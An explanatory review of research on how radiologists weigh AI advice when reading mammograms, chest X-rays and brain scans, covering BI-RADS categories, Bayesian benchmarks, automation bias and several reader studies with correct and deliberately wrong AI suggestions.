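# How radiologists use AI advice: following wrong readings and underweighting correct ones

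## How radiologists read images with AI, and how reliance on it is measured

Radiologists are physicians who diagnose disease from medical images such as CT scans, chest X-rays and mammograms (breast X-rays). Many now use artificial intelligence (AI) software that analyses the same image and gives its own assessment. The software usually advises and the radiologist decides. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) note in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* that the AI tools the US Food and Drug Administration has approved for clinical decisions typically play a supporting role. The benefit of such a tool therefore depends on both its accuracy and how radiologists use its advice. A radiologist can make a mistake by following wrong advice or by disregarding correct advice.

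### What the radiologist decides

Most women who come for a screening mammogram have no symptoms and no cancer. The radiologist decides whether to send each woman home until the next screening round or recall her for more images. Radiologists record their judgement in BI-RADS categories, a standard code that the American College of Radiology (ACR) maintains. A 1999 US regulation requires every mammography report to include a final category, according to the review *How Does ACR BI-RADS® v2025 Change the Radiologist’s Approach?* The ACR's *Mammography Lexicon Summary Form* (2025) gives the current scale, which ties each category to a course of action and, in most cases, to a range of probabilities of cancer.

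| BI-RADS category | Meaning | What follows | Likelihood of cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Incomplete | Recall for more images, or comparison with earlier ones | Not applicable |
| 1 | Negative | Routine screening | Essentially 0% |
| 2 | Benign | Routine screening | Essentially 0% |
| 3 | Probably benign | Follow-up at six months, or continued surveillance | Above 0%, up to 2% |
| 4A | Low suspicion | Biopsy | Above 2%, up to 10% |
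| 4B | Moderate suspicion | Biopsy | Above 10%, up to 50% |
| 4C | High suspicion | Biopsy | Above 50%, below 95% |
| 5 | Highly suggestive of cancer | Biopsy | 95% or more |

In practice, a screening examination counts as positive when it leads to additional images, as the ACR (2025) stresses in its notes on the new edition. Radiologists in experiments often have to give more detail. In *Impact of artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening with mammography* (Dang, Chazard and colleagues, 2022), twelve radiologists marked the most suspicious lesion in each breast and gave it a BI-RADS category and a level of suspicion.

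A chest X-ray is usually ordered by another doctor because the patient has a complaint. The radiologist must judge several possible abnormalities at once, often with the help of the patient's history. Agarwal and colleagues give the example of an opacity, a pale patch on the lung that could be fluid, pus or blood. If the patient has had a persistent cough, the likely explanation is pus from pneumonia, but without the cough, cancer becomes more likely.

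Both tasks involve a probability and a threshold for action. In the model that Agarwal and colleagues use, a radiologist recommends follow-up when the odds of disease exceed the harm of a false alarm divided by the harm of a missed case. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is odds of one to nine, or a probability of 10%. Taken literally, a rule to biopsy anything above 2% implies that a missed cancer is 49 times as bad as an unneeded biopsy. Two radiologists can therefore agree on the probability and still act differently, and advice can change a radiologist's estimate substantially without changing the decision.

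### What the software shows

Computer aids for radiologists have existed for about thirty years. In the older ones, engineers specified by hand the shapes, sizes and textures to look for. Current programs use deep learning to extract the relevant features from large collections of images, according to *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* (Brady, Allen and colleagues, 2024), a joint statement by radiology societies on three continents.

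The simplest output is a mark on a suspicious spot in the image, which by itself doesn't show how suspicious the spot is. Other programs assign a category to the whole examination. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, used a commercial mammography system that rated each examination positive or negative and also placed markers on the images. A program can also give a probability. Agarwal and colleagues showed their participants the output of CheXpert, an academic model trained on 224,316 chest X-rays. It assigns a probability to each abnormality on a list, using only the image and not the patient's history.

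The timing of AI output also varies. In concurrent reading, the output is on the screen while the radiologist looks at the image. In second-reader use, it appears only after the radiologist has made a first assessment. The software can also read the image first and the radiologist then reviews its findings, or it can just sort the queue by urgency (triage). Second-reader use has an advantage for measuring reliance because it produces an unaided read, an assessment made before the radiologist saw any AI output.

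### Scoring a read

Researchers score reads against a reference answer, called the diagnostic standard. In mammography it can come from biopsies and later follow-up; Al-Bazzaz and colleagues used two years of follow-up to separate women with cancer from healthy ones. This is seldom possible for chest X-rays, because many chest conditions have no definitive test, and where one exists, doctors tend to order it for patients whose X-ray already looked suspicious. Agarwal and colleagues therefore asked five experienced chest specialists to give a probability for every case, and counted an abnormality as present when the average exceeded 50%. Accuracy in their study means agreement with that panel, so an error shared by the panel and the participants would be scored as correct.

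Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that a reader calls positive, and specificity is the share of healthy cases that the reader calls negative. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews the Swedish MASAI screening trial, in which two radiologists read the comparison group's mammograms without AI, as is standard. Their sensitivity was 73.8% and their specificity was 98.5%. They found 5.0 cancers per 1,000 women, and another 1.76 per 1,000 were diagnosed between screening rounds.

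Both measures depend on where the researcher draws the line between positive and negative, so the same reads could get different scores under different cutoffs. *Evaluation of an artificial intelligence support system for breast cancer screening*, a Chinese study, treated BI-RADS 1 to 3 as benign and 4 to 5 as malignant. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with trainee doctors, kept category 3 separate.

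The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity against the false-positive rate at every possible cut-off, so the area under it (AUC) does not depend on choosing a single cut-off. The AUC equals the chance that a randomly chosen diseased case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1.0 for perfect ranking. Because it depends only on the ranking, a reader who halved every stated probability would have the same AUC.

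### Combining two pieces of evidence

Suppose a radiologist, reading alone, puts the chance of disease at 20%, which is odds of one to four, or 0.25. The software, which is known to flag 80% of diseased cases and 20% of healthy ones, flags the image. A flag is therefore four times as common with disease as without it. If this evidence is independent of what the radiologist saw, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by four, giving odds of 1, or a 50% chance of disease.

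Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. The log-odds of 20% are about −1.39, the evidence from the flag adds 1.39, and the sum is zero, which is the log-odds of 50%. The Bayesian benchmark is the probability you get by combining both sources correctly.

Independence here means that, among patients who all have the disease, or who all lack it, the software's output does not vary with the radiologist's own impression. That is a strong assumption when both have examined the same image, because the shadow that worried the radiologist may also have triggered the flag. Suppose that, among images that gave this radiologist the same impression, a flag is only twice as common with disease as without. The odds of disease should then rise from 0.25 to 0.5, a probability of 33%. A radiologist who still multiplies the odds by four, and arrives at 50%, has counted some of the evidence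 twice. Agarwal and colleagues call this error signal-dependence neglect.

They describe departures from the benchmark with an equation that they take from the economist Grether:

log-odds after advice = b × (log of the AI's evidence) + d × (log-odds of the unaided read)

A Bayesian reader gives both weights a value of one and counts as the AI's evidence only what it adds to the reader's own. A reader with b smaller than d gives the AI's evidence less weight than their own, which is called automation neglect. A reader with b larger than d overweights the AI. In the example with independent evidence, the AI's evidence should multiply the odds by four. If d = 1, a reader with b = 0.5 only doubles the odds and ends at 33%, while a reader with b = 1.5 multiplies them by eight and ends at 67%.

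Errors in weighting the AI's flag can cancel errors about how much it overlaps with the reader's own evidence. If the flag deserves a factor of two, a reader who wrongly treats it as independent evidence but gives it half weight still reaches the correct answer of 33%. Researchers cannot separate the two errors from a single case, so they need many cases with varied AI output.

### Two ways of detecting misuse

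One method compares a reader's accuracy when the AI is right with the same reader's accuracy when it is wrong. Readers don't have to state probabilities, so the method works with BI-RADS categories, and it measures harm in missed cancers and unnecessary recalls. Experimenters can also attach deliberately wrong suggestions to chosen cases instead of waiting for the software to make mistakes.

A gap between the two accuracies does not prove that the advice caused the errors, because the cancers that software misses may be faint ones that radiologists miss as well. The trainee simulation mentioned above counted every response that matched the AI's incorrect suggestion as automation bias, even if the trainee would have made the same mistake alone. An unaided read helps distinguish such mistakes from those the advice caused. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) lists the possible outcomes when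 a person's first decision differs from the advice. Someone who was right and receives wrong advice can keep their answer or switch, and switching is over-reliance. Someone who was wrong and receives correct advice can also keep their answer or switch. If the first decision matches the advice, researchers cannot infer reliance from the outcome.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, shows that measured reliance depends on the scoring rule. Under the traditional rule, a person who starts out wrong, gets wrong advice and stays wrong counts as over-reliant, even though the advice changed nothing. Newer measures leave such cases out. Among suggestions that contradict a person's initial answer, relative AI reliance is the share of correct ones the person adopts, and relative self-reliance is the share of wrong ones the person resists. *Knowing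 About Knowing* (2023) also tracks the switch rate, which is how often people adopt advice they initially disagree with. This measures how much people defer, but not whether they defer in the right cases. Of the 22 experiments reviewed, 20 used novices, so the measures can be applied to radiology more safely than the results can.

If radiologists commit to an unaided answer and see the AI's output a minute later, they may stick to that answer, and any change may come partly from looking twice. Researchers can instead separate the unaided and AI-aided readings with a wash-out period, hoping that readers forget the images. Dang and colleagues waited four weeks, and Al-Bazzaz and colleagues waited six.

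Even when a radiologist's unaided read is known, following wrong advice is not always a mistake in reasoning. In the example above, the radiologist who moves from 20% to 50% has reasoned perfectly, even if the patient turns out to be healthy and the move was away from the truth. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) argues that, for this reason, the usual definition of appropriate reliance (accept advice when it is right, reject it when it is wrong) leads to contradictions. Suppose a radiologist and the software disagree about whether a finding is present on 100 images, and the software is right on 80. If nothing distinguishes those 80 from the other 20, the radiologist does best by always adopting the software's answer. This gets 80 images right but means accepting all 20 wrong suggestions, which looks like extreme over-reliance under the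 usual definition. A radiologist who switched on a random half would accept only 10 wrong suggestions but would be right on only 50 images.

Guo and colleagues therefore split the loss into reliance loss, which comes from deferring too often or too seldom overall, and discrimination loss, which comes from deferring on the wrong cases. If the images did contain enough information to tell the 80 from the 20, a reader who switched on 80 disagreements picked at random would defer the right number of times but be right only 68 times, and the shortfall from 100 would all be discrimination loss.

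The other method compares the reader's stated probability with the Bayesian benchmark. It can detect too much or too little weight on the AI's advice, whether the AI was right or wrong, and it can detect shifts too small to change a decision. However, readers must state probabilities, which few do in daily work. Researchers must also estimate how informative the AI's output is once the reader's own impression is taken into account, which again requires unaided reads. Any error in the diagnostic standard carries over to the benchmark. The weights also don't explain why readers misweight the advice. Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether their participants update incorrectly or update correctly from a mistaken picture of how the AI works. Finally, an average weight can hide differences between cases. A reader who ignores the AI on nine cases and follows it completely on the tenth may look,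 on average, like someone who mildly discounts it.

### Automation bias and calibration

Some of the confusion in this literature comes from vocabulary. In medicine and psychology, automation bias is a behaviour. *Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011) defines it as a tendency to over-rely on automation. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, an article on hiring software, quotes a fuller definition by Mosier and colleagues, in which people use automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". This leads to omission errors, in which people overlook a problem because the machine did not flag it, and commission errors, in which they act on a machine's wrong instruction. For example, a radiologist may make an omission error when software wrongly rates a mammogram as clear.

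Agarwal and colleagues use "automation bias" for a weighting in which b is larger than d. This does not always coincide with accepting a suggestion in place of one's own checking. A radiologist may study an image with great care and still give the AI's probability too much weight, while another may barely look, adopt the answer of a nearly perfect program, and end up close to the Bayesian benchmark. Here "automation bias" refers only to accepting a suggestion this way, and "overweighting the AI" refers to the weighting.

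Calibration also has two meanings. Stated probabilities are calibrated when they match frequencies, so that one in five of the cases a reader puts at 20% has the disease. To check whether miscalibration of this kind drove their results, Agarwal and colleagues converted each radiologist's stated probabilities into observed frequencies of disease. Reliance is calibrated when a reader accepts advice more often when it is right than when it is wrong, and to a degree that fits the adviser's reliability. In Sánchez's description, a clinician whose reliance is calibrated forms a view first, treats the AI's output as one item of evidence, and investigates any disagreement. A radiologist can have well-calibrated probabilities when reading alone and still handle advice badly, for instance by raising an estimate only to 33% when the evidence supports 50%.

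In experiments that compare correct with incorrect AI advice, even very experienced radiologists follow wrong suggestions. Economists who use the Bayesian benchmark report that radiologists give the AI too little weight. Radiologists therefore appear to rely on AI both too much and too little. It is still unclear whether a single failure of calibration produces both results or whether they are separate failures that need different remedies.

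## The Cologne mammography experiment with planted wrong suggestions

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether radiologists give a mammogram the wrong BI-RADS category when an AI system suggests it. The researchers, led from University Hospital Cologne, simulated the AI and planted errors in some of its suggestions. Sánchez considers the experiment the clearest experimental estimate of automation bias among clinicians.

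### Readers, cases and suggestions

The 27 participants fell into three groups. According to *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment* in the trade magazine Diagnostic Imaging, 11 inexperienced radiologists had read mammograms for an average of five months, 11 moderately experienced ones for 13 months, and five very experienced ones for 129.6 months, or almost 11 years. Their overall experience was longer, averaging 2.8, 5.4 and 15.2 years, according to *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* (2023) on the radiology news site AuntMinnie. The "moderately experienced" readers were therefore fairly new to mammography, and the results for very experienced readers come from only five people.

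Each radiologist assigned BI-RADS categories to 50 mammograms from 2017 to 2019. According to Sánchez, they believed that the suggestions came from a newly developed AI product. The interface looked like a real AI product. Screenshots in RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* show it loading a mammogram, evaluating it and displaying the result with a heat map that the reader could switch off.

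The first ten mammograms were a training set, and the suggested category was correct every time. Sánchez says they were meant to establish the system's credibility. The suggestion was wrong for 12 of the other 40.

### Accuracy with right and wrong suggestions

| Group | Readers | Correct when the suggestion was right (SD) | Correct when the suggestion was wrong (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% (11.7) | 19.8% (14.0) |
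| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% (10.1) | 24.8% (11.6) |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% (4.2) | 45.5% (9.1) |

The gap was statistically significant in every group. When the suggestions were right, the three groups did not differ significantly. Dratsch told RSNA that he had expected wrong advice to affect the less experienced readers but was surprised by its effect on the very experienced ones.

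These percentages are based on exact BI-RADS categories. Answering 1 when the correct category is 2 counts as an error, even though both categories send the woman back to routine screening. Answering 2 when the correct category is 5 also counts as one error, but it could leave a cancer untreated. The 45.5% therefore doesn't mean that experienced radiologists missed half the cancers.

Dratsch and colleagues calculated a "degree of bias" for suggestions that were too high. It averaged 4.0 among inexperienced readers, 2.4 among moderately experienced readers and 1.2 among very experienced readers, and the inexperienced group differed significantly from each of the others. These results don't show that experience also protects against suggestions that are too low.

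Inexperienced readers gave the AI's accuracy a median rating of nine out of ten and their own BI-RADS skills a median of two, according to Diagnostic Imaging. Dratsch and colleagues suggest that low confidence may make these readers more vulnerable to wrong advice. That is plausible, but these readers also had the least skill, and the experiment cannot separate the effects of confidence and skill.

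### Comparison with copying the AI

Someone who copied every suggestion without looking at the images would have scored 28 out of 40, or 70%. If the percentages in the table cover the 40 test cases, inexperienced readers averaged about 22.3 correct answers on the 28 cases with correct suggestions and 2.4 on the 12 with wrong ones, for a total of 24.7 out of 40, or 62%. This arithmetic is not from Dratsch and colleagues.

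The percentages may not cover exactly those 40 cases. If 11 readers each judged 12 wrongly advised cases, they would give 132 answers, and no whole number of correct answers out of 132 rounds to 19.8%. If they each judged 11, they would give 121 answers, and 24 correct ones make 19.8%. The other two groups' percentages also fit 11 cases per reader (30 of 121 and 25 of 55) but not 12. By the same test, the percentages for right suggestions fit 35 cases per reader. Only 28 of the test cases had a right suggestion, so the count may include some training cases. This inference from rounding assumes that every reader's percentage rests on the same number of cases.

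The comparison with copying comes out a little worse for the radiologists if the percentages apply to all 50 cases:

| Cases covered | Inexperienced | Moderately experienced | Very experienced | Copying every suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 test cases | 62% | 64% | 71% | 70% |
| All 50 cases | 65% | 68% | 73% | 76% |

On either assumption, the two less experienced groups would have scored higher by copying. The very experienced readers did about as well as copying on the first assumption and slightly worse on the second.

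Readers lost correct answers both by rejecting right suggestions and by failing to correct wrong ones. In the 40-case version, inexperienced readers rejected about 5.7 of the 28 right suggestions and found the right category in only 2.4 of the 12 cases where the suggestion was wrong. They got about three fewer cases right than someone who copied every suggestion would have. Compared with copying, very experienced readers lost 5.0 cases by rejecting right suggestions and gained 5.5 by overruling wrong ones.

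Dratsch and colleagues worry that radiologists who come to trust an AI may "start mindlessly following" its results, in a passage quoted in Health Imaging's *How 'mindlessly' following AI guidance impacts radiologist performance*. Readers who did that would have scored 100% with right suggestions and 0% with wrong ones. But every group disagreed with the AI in about a fifth of the cases where it was right. Some of these disagreements may have been harmless, such as answering 1 instead of 2, but they show that the readers were forming their own opinions.

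Inexperienced readers had trouble telling good suggestions from bad. They agreed with the AI in 79.7% of the cases where it was right and at most 80.2% of those where it was wrong. The second figure is an upper limit because a reader who rejected the AI's wrong category could still have chosen another wrong one. At that limit, they would have agreed with the AI about equally often whether it was right or wrong. Very experienced readers agreed with 82.3% of right suggestions and at most 54.5% of wrong ones, so they could tell them apart somewhat. Experience made a large difference to how often readers corrected wrong advice, but almost none to how often they agreed with right advice.

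### How much of the gap the AI caused

Dratsch and colleagues acknowledge that they had no unaided readings for comparison, so the fall from 79.7% to 19.8% does not measure how much harm the wrong advice did.

The gap could combine the help from correct suggestions, the harm from wrong ones, and any difference in difficulty between the two sets of cases. If an inexperienced reader working alone would have got half of each set right, correct suggestions added 30 percentage points and wrong ones took away 30. If the same reader would have got 60% of the correctly advised cases and 40% of the wrongly advised ones right, the help was 20 points, the harm was 20 points, and the other 20 came from the difference in difficulty. The published results fit both possibilities equally well.

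Sánchez credits the experiment with strong internal validity because it compares the same readers under right and wrong advice. That comparison controls for differences between readers but not between cases. Controlling for cases would require showing each mammogram with a right suggestion to some readers and a wrong one to others, or having the readers see the same cases without advice, as readers did in an eye-tracking study that Sánchez also reviews.

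Two results still give good reason to think that the suggestions changed people's answers. When the suggestions were right, radiologists with five months of experience reading mammograms did as well as colleagues with almost eleven years. Easy cases could explain this, but it is more likely that the suggestions helped the beginners. Also, when the AI's category was too high, the inexperienced readers' errors leaned towards it more than other readers' errors did. Hard cases would produce more errors, but there is no obvious reason why those errors should match a planted suggestion.

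There is less evidence for the five very experienced readers. Their 45.5% is probably 25 correct answers out of 55, and one more correct answer from each reader would have raised it by nine points. A gap of 37 points is hard to explain by difficulty alone, but how much of it the AI caused is unknown.

### Ten correct suggestions, then 30% errors

The AI was right in all ten training cases, so the radiologists could reasonably expect it to be right again. Its accuracy dropped to 70% in the 40 test cases. The inexperienced readers' rating of nine out of ten fits the training cases better than the test cases, although a rating is not a probability.

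To notice the change, the readers had to recognise wrong suggestions as wrong, which is hard for a beginner. A radiologist who rates her own skill at two out of ten and disagrees with an apparently excellent program will tend to conclude that she is mistaken. Following some of the wrong suggestions was therefore partly a sensible response to misleading evidence about the program. The experiment shows what happens when a program becomes less reliable without its users knowing, which could also happen in a hospital after a change of scanner or patient population.

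Sánchez objects that 12 errors in 40 cases is far above the error rate of systems in clinical use. Experimenters use such high rates because they need enough errors to measure an effect, but too many would reveal that the errors were planted. *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* (Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues, 2023), a companion experiment with some of the same researchers, made 27% of suggestions wrong and kept most errors to a single category so that readers wouldn't lose trust.

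It is unclear which way the high error rate biases the result. Frequent errors give radiologists more chances to become suspicious, so they might follow a larger share of the wrong suggestions from a program that is almost always right, though they would also see far fewer wrong suggestions.

The program's error rate also determines which kind of mistake lowers accuracy more. If the inexperienced readers' two percentages are held fixed and 30% of suggestions are wrong, mistakes on wrongly advised cases lower overall accuracy by 24 percentage points, and mistakes on correctly advised cases lower it by 14. If only 5% of suggestions were wrong, the losses would be 4 and 19 points. (This calculation, too, is not from Dratsch and colleagues.) The percentages would probably shift with a better program, but as wrong suggestions become rarer, departing from right ones clearly accounts for more of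 the total error.

The setting was also artificial because the readings had no consequences for any patient, as Sánchez points out, and because a simulated system may not err on the same images as a real one. Real programs tend to fail on unusual or ambiguous images, but a planted error can be on a clear one, where a careful reader should find it easier to catch.

### Experience and false marks in brain scans

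A later study from Munich included unaided readings, which the Cologne experiment lacked. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) asked nine radiologists to look for aneurysms, arterial bulges that can burst, on magnetic resonance images of the brain's blood vessels. Three were residents with 6 to 12 months of neuroradiology, three were board-certified radiologists, and three were board-certified neuroradiologists.

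The AI was mdbrain, a real commercial program. The researchers chose ten examinations in which it had marked at least one aneurysm that wasn't there and ten in which all its marks were correct. The false marks pointed to normal structures, such as a loop in a vessel or a funnel-shaped widening where a branch begins. Each radiologist read all 20 examinations twice, once with the AI's marks and once without, at least four weeks apart. As in Cologne, the researchers built trust beforehand, here with five sample cases in which the AI was right. They also told readers to look at the AI's marks before the original images.

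Readers rated each artery segment from 1 (aneurysm certainly absent) to 4 (certainly present) and could recommend a follow-up examination. The table shows the results for the falsely marked places, with 30 ratings per group in each condition.

| Group | Rated "certainly absent" without AI | Rated "certainly absent" with AI | Follow-up MRIs recommended without AI | Follow-up MRIs recommended with AI |
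|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 19 (63.3%) | 7 (23.3%) | 9 | 21 |
| Moderately experienced | 18 (60.0%) | 14 (46.7%) | 7 | 9 |
| Very experienced | 19 (63.3%) | 19 (63.3%) | 8 | 6 |

Only the inexperienced readers' ratings and recommendations changed significantly. Most of the ratings that rose with AI had been "certainly absent" without it, so the false marks also affected cases that had not been in doubt. Yet the same readers gained the most when the program was right. Their sensitivity rose from 69% to 100%, while their specificity fell from 81% to 66%, a drop that was not statistically significant. The very experienced readers already found nearly all the aneurysms without AI. With it, they took 118 seconds per examination instead of 154, and the false marks did not sway them as a group.

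The very experienced readers failed to rule out an aneurysm in 11 of 30 ratings when a false mark was on the screen, and in just as many when they saw no marks. Without the unaided readings, the 11 ratings with false marks would have looked like automation bias. Some of the wrong answers that very experienced radiologists gave in Cologne may also have been mistakes they would have made without the AI's suggestion.

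The Munich study is too small to show that experience makes radiologists immune to wrong AI suggestions. Each group had three readers, and a shift of four ratings among the moderately experienced was not significant, so the study could easily have missed a similar effect among the very experienced. It also tested only false-positive suggestions. Kim and colleagues think readers could conceivably miss more aneurysms if the AI failed to mark them, particularly as many participants trusted the software to be highly sensitive. The two studies largely agree on false positives, since the very experienced readers in Cologne were also the least biased towards categories that were too high.

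The type of advice may explain part of the remaining difference. When a mark on an artery wrongly indicates an aneurysm, a specialist can often look at that spot and see that it is a vessel loop. A suggested BI-RADS category rates how suspicious something looks, and there may be no single detail that refutes it.

Half the Munich examinations had false marks, which is an artificially large share. Among patients flagged by such a program in practice, however, false marks could be even more common. Kim and colleagues estimate that if 2% of people have an aneurysm and the software performs as published studies suggest, it would raise a false alarm in about 16% of all examinations. Roughly nine in ten flagged patients would then have no aneurysm.

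Two participants told the researchers that they would feel compelled to follow up an AI-positive finding for legal reasons even when they doubted it. Kim and colleagues heard this from some of the more experienced readers. In a hospital, a false mark could therefore lead an experienced radiologist to order another scan without changing her opinion of the image.

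## Mammograms on which the AI missed the cancer

When software fails to mark a cancer, a radiologist who relies on it may send the woman home until the next screening round. Researchers measured this effect about twenty years ago with an older technology, computer-aided detection (CAD).

### A test of computer-aided detection in 2004

The program, R2 ImageChecker, marked areas of a mammogram that might contain an abnormality. In one early evaluation, its sensitivity was around 90%, but it also placed an average of about two marks on each case. In a British trial, 50 readers judged 180 mammograms with and without the program, and using it made no significant difference to their sensitivity or specificity.

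Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, studied how often readers go wrong when the program does. The trial included only about 16 cancers that the program had missed, so they assembled a new set of 60 cases with 20 such cancers. The program had placed no marks on nine of these and had marked only the wrong places on the other 11. The set also included ten cancers that the program had marked correctly and 30 healthy cases.

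Twenty readers from the trial, 12 of them radiologists, judged the new set with the program's marks and found only 52% of the cancers. The cancers might have been hard to see, so Alberdi and colleagues gave the same cases to 19 other readers without the marks. These readers found 68%.

| Cases | Correct decisions with the program | Correct decisions without it |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers marked correctly | 81% | 90% |
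| Cancers marked only in the wrong place | 53% | 66% |
| Cancers with no marks | 21% | 46% |
| Healthy cases with marks | 92% | 87% |
| Healthy cases with no marks | 94% | 88% |

Some of the cancers were probably invisible on a mammogram. Six senior readers re-examined the mammograms knowing where each cancer was, and based on their answers, Alberdi and colleagues excluded six cancers, including four that the program had not marked. Readers with the program found 33% of the remaining unmarked cancers, while readers without it found 54%.

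Alberdi and colleagues planned the second group only after seeing the first group's results, so they could not assign readers to the two groups at random, and the groups may have differed in how readily they recalled women. Readers without the program also found more of the correctly marked cancers, even though the marks should have helped the other group, and they recalled more healthy women. These two differences were mostly not statistically significant, but both are consistent with the readers without the program recalling women more readily. If the nine-point gap on correctly marked cancers reflects a general difference between the groups, that difference also accounts for nine of the 21 points on the visible unmarked cancers, leaving 12, and for nine of the 12 points on cancers marked in the wrong place, leaving three. This subtraction is not from Alberdi and colleagues. There is therefore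 fair evidence that missing marks did harm, but little evidence that misplaced marks did.

Alberdi and colleagues offer two explanations. Readers may have searched less carefully when they saw no marks, or they may have noticed the abnormality and taken the missing mark as a sign that it was harmless. The program's makers had designed it to find abnormalities, not to judge whether they were harmless.

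Readers had reason to trust a missing mark, since the program marked most healthy mammograms. In each 60-case set of the earlier trial, only one or two unmarked mammograms showed cancer and 6 to 11 did not. In the new set, 9 of the 27 unmarked mammograms showed cancer, and nobody had told the readers that the program would do worse. Some didn't notice the change. Of the ten who returned a questionnaire, five found the marks more useful than before because fewer were distracting.

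The readers in the 2004 study viewed films on a roller and saw the program's marks on a paper printout. Current programs use deep learning, show their marks on the screen and usually give each one a score. They can also be much more selective, so it was unclear whether the 2004 result would apply to them.

### The Nottingham eye-tracking study

Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, tested a current program from Lunit with ten readers from Britain's NHS Breast Screening Programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. Each reader judged 60 mammograms alone and the same 60 with the program six weeks later, while cameras tracked their eyes. The program marked any region it scored 10 or more out of 100.

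The set contained 40 cancers. The program had marked 26 of them and missed 14, and it had put false marks on 14 of the 20 healthy cases. On the missed cancers, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% when reading alone to 39% with AI, or from about ten of the 14 cancers to five or six. On the falsely marked healthy cases, median specificity rose from 21% to 39%, so readers raised fewer false alarms with the false marks than without them.

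All ten readers seem to have found fewer of these cancers with AI, so the fall in sensitivity does not seem to be due to one or two unusual readers. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* gives a p-value of 0.002 for the fall, which is the lowest value that the test Taib and colleagues used can give with ten pairs of scores. If the AI made no difference, each reader would be as likely to improve as to get worse, and all ten would change in the same direction about twice in 1,024 tries, a probability of about 0.002.

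Hard cases can't explain the fall either, because the same readers saw the same cancers both times. The order of the rounds is a more serious problem. The unaided round always came first, and by the second the readers may have become less willing to recall anyone, for reasons unrelated to the AI. That would lower sensitivity and raise specificity, which is what happened. But recalls fell by 32 percentage points on the cancers the AI missed and by only 18 on the healthy cases it falsely marked. If general reluctance lowered recalls by 18 points in both groups, the absence of AI marks would explain the other 14 points on the missed cancers. A control group that read twice without AI would have shown how large the general change was.

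Taib and colleagues' conference abstract does not give readers' sensitivity on the 26 correctly marked cancers. That figure would also help, because readers who had merely grown reluctant to report cancer would have missed more of those too. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, quotes Taib and colleagues as saying that true suggestions "did not alter fixation behavior", but a reader can look at a cancer in the same way and reach a different decision. Another eye-tracking experiment, *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, gives better evidence that correct marks can help. On 150 mammograms, half of them with cancer, radiologists had a higher average AUC with AI than without it.

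The changes in gaze were small. On the missed cancers, readers made 0.44 fixations per second with AI and 0.47 without, a difference of less than one fixation over a 25-second reading. Fixations also became shorter, from 0.56 to 0.54 seconds. AuntMinnie reports the shorter fixations for the missed cancers, but Taib and colleagues report them in their abstract for the falsely marked healthy cases.

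Taib and colleagues conclude that reduced search led readers to overlook lesions. But the changes in search were so small that they probably do not explain the whole fall, although even one skipped glance could matter if it would have landed on the cancer. Some readers probably saw the lesion and decided against recall because the AI had not marked it, as Alberdi and colleagues suspected of the readers in their study.

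### Why missing marks may be harder to resist

An experienced reader can check a false mark and dismiss it, but can only catch a cancer the software left unmarked by searching the whole image as carefully as if there were no software. Readers also see many false marks in ordinary work and learn to discount them, whereas they may not learn of a missed cancer until the woman returns with symptoms.

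The scores the AI gave its marks may also have affected readers' decisions. AuntMinnie describes one healthy mammogram on which the program placed three marks, two scored at 35 out of 100 and one at 10. Six of the ten readers marked it for recall when reading alone, but only two did with AI. Taib and colleagues count these marks as false-positive suggestions, but a worried reader could take a score of 35 as reassurance, and would then be following the AI rather than dismissing it.

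The median reader still recalled about six in ten of these healthy women (a specificity of 39%), so Hall is too generous in concluding that readers handled false marks well and maintained "good specificity". The false marks may also have caused some recalls, if readers would have recalled even fewer women in a second round without marks.

Most of the Nottingham readers were very experienced. Less experienced readers may not show the same asymmetry, since false marks swayed the inexperienced radiologists in the Munich aneurysm study.

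### Changes of mind in a list full of cancers

Al-Bazzaz and colleagues also found that AI made radiologists less likely to recall women. Their 758 mammograms came from 379 women with cancer and 379 without. Two of three radiologists read each mammogram, and any that either flagged went to a consensus discussion for a decision. As in Nottingham, the radiologists first read without AI, and the program came from Lunit. It counted an examination as positive at a score of 40 or more, a threshold that earlier research had matched to the specificity of an average screening radiologist.

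| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Original screening | 61% | 98% |
| Study radiologists without AI | 81% | 67% |
| Study radiologists with AI | 75% | 86% |
| AI alone | 69% | 96% |

Without AI, the study radiologists recalled far more women than the original screeners had. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think the radiologists gradually realised that the list contained many cancers and lowered their threshold for recall. With AI, the number of cancers they found and the number of healthy women they recalled both moved towards the program's results. They missed 39 cancers that they had found without AI and found 16 that they had missed without it, a net loss of 23, and they recalled 71 fewer healthy women.

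That is about three false alarms avoided for each additional cancer missed, which is a bad trade for anyone who considers a miss nine times as bad as a false alarm. The ratio would be different in ordinary screening, where cancers are rare, but radiologists there already have a specificity of about 98%, so the AI could prevent few false alarms.

Readers switched from positive to negative 168 times and from negative to positive only six times. They had fewer opportunities to switch to positive, since the program flagged 36% of the examinations and they had together flagged 59% without it. In 57 of the 168 switches to negative, the woman had cancer.

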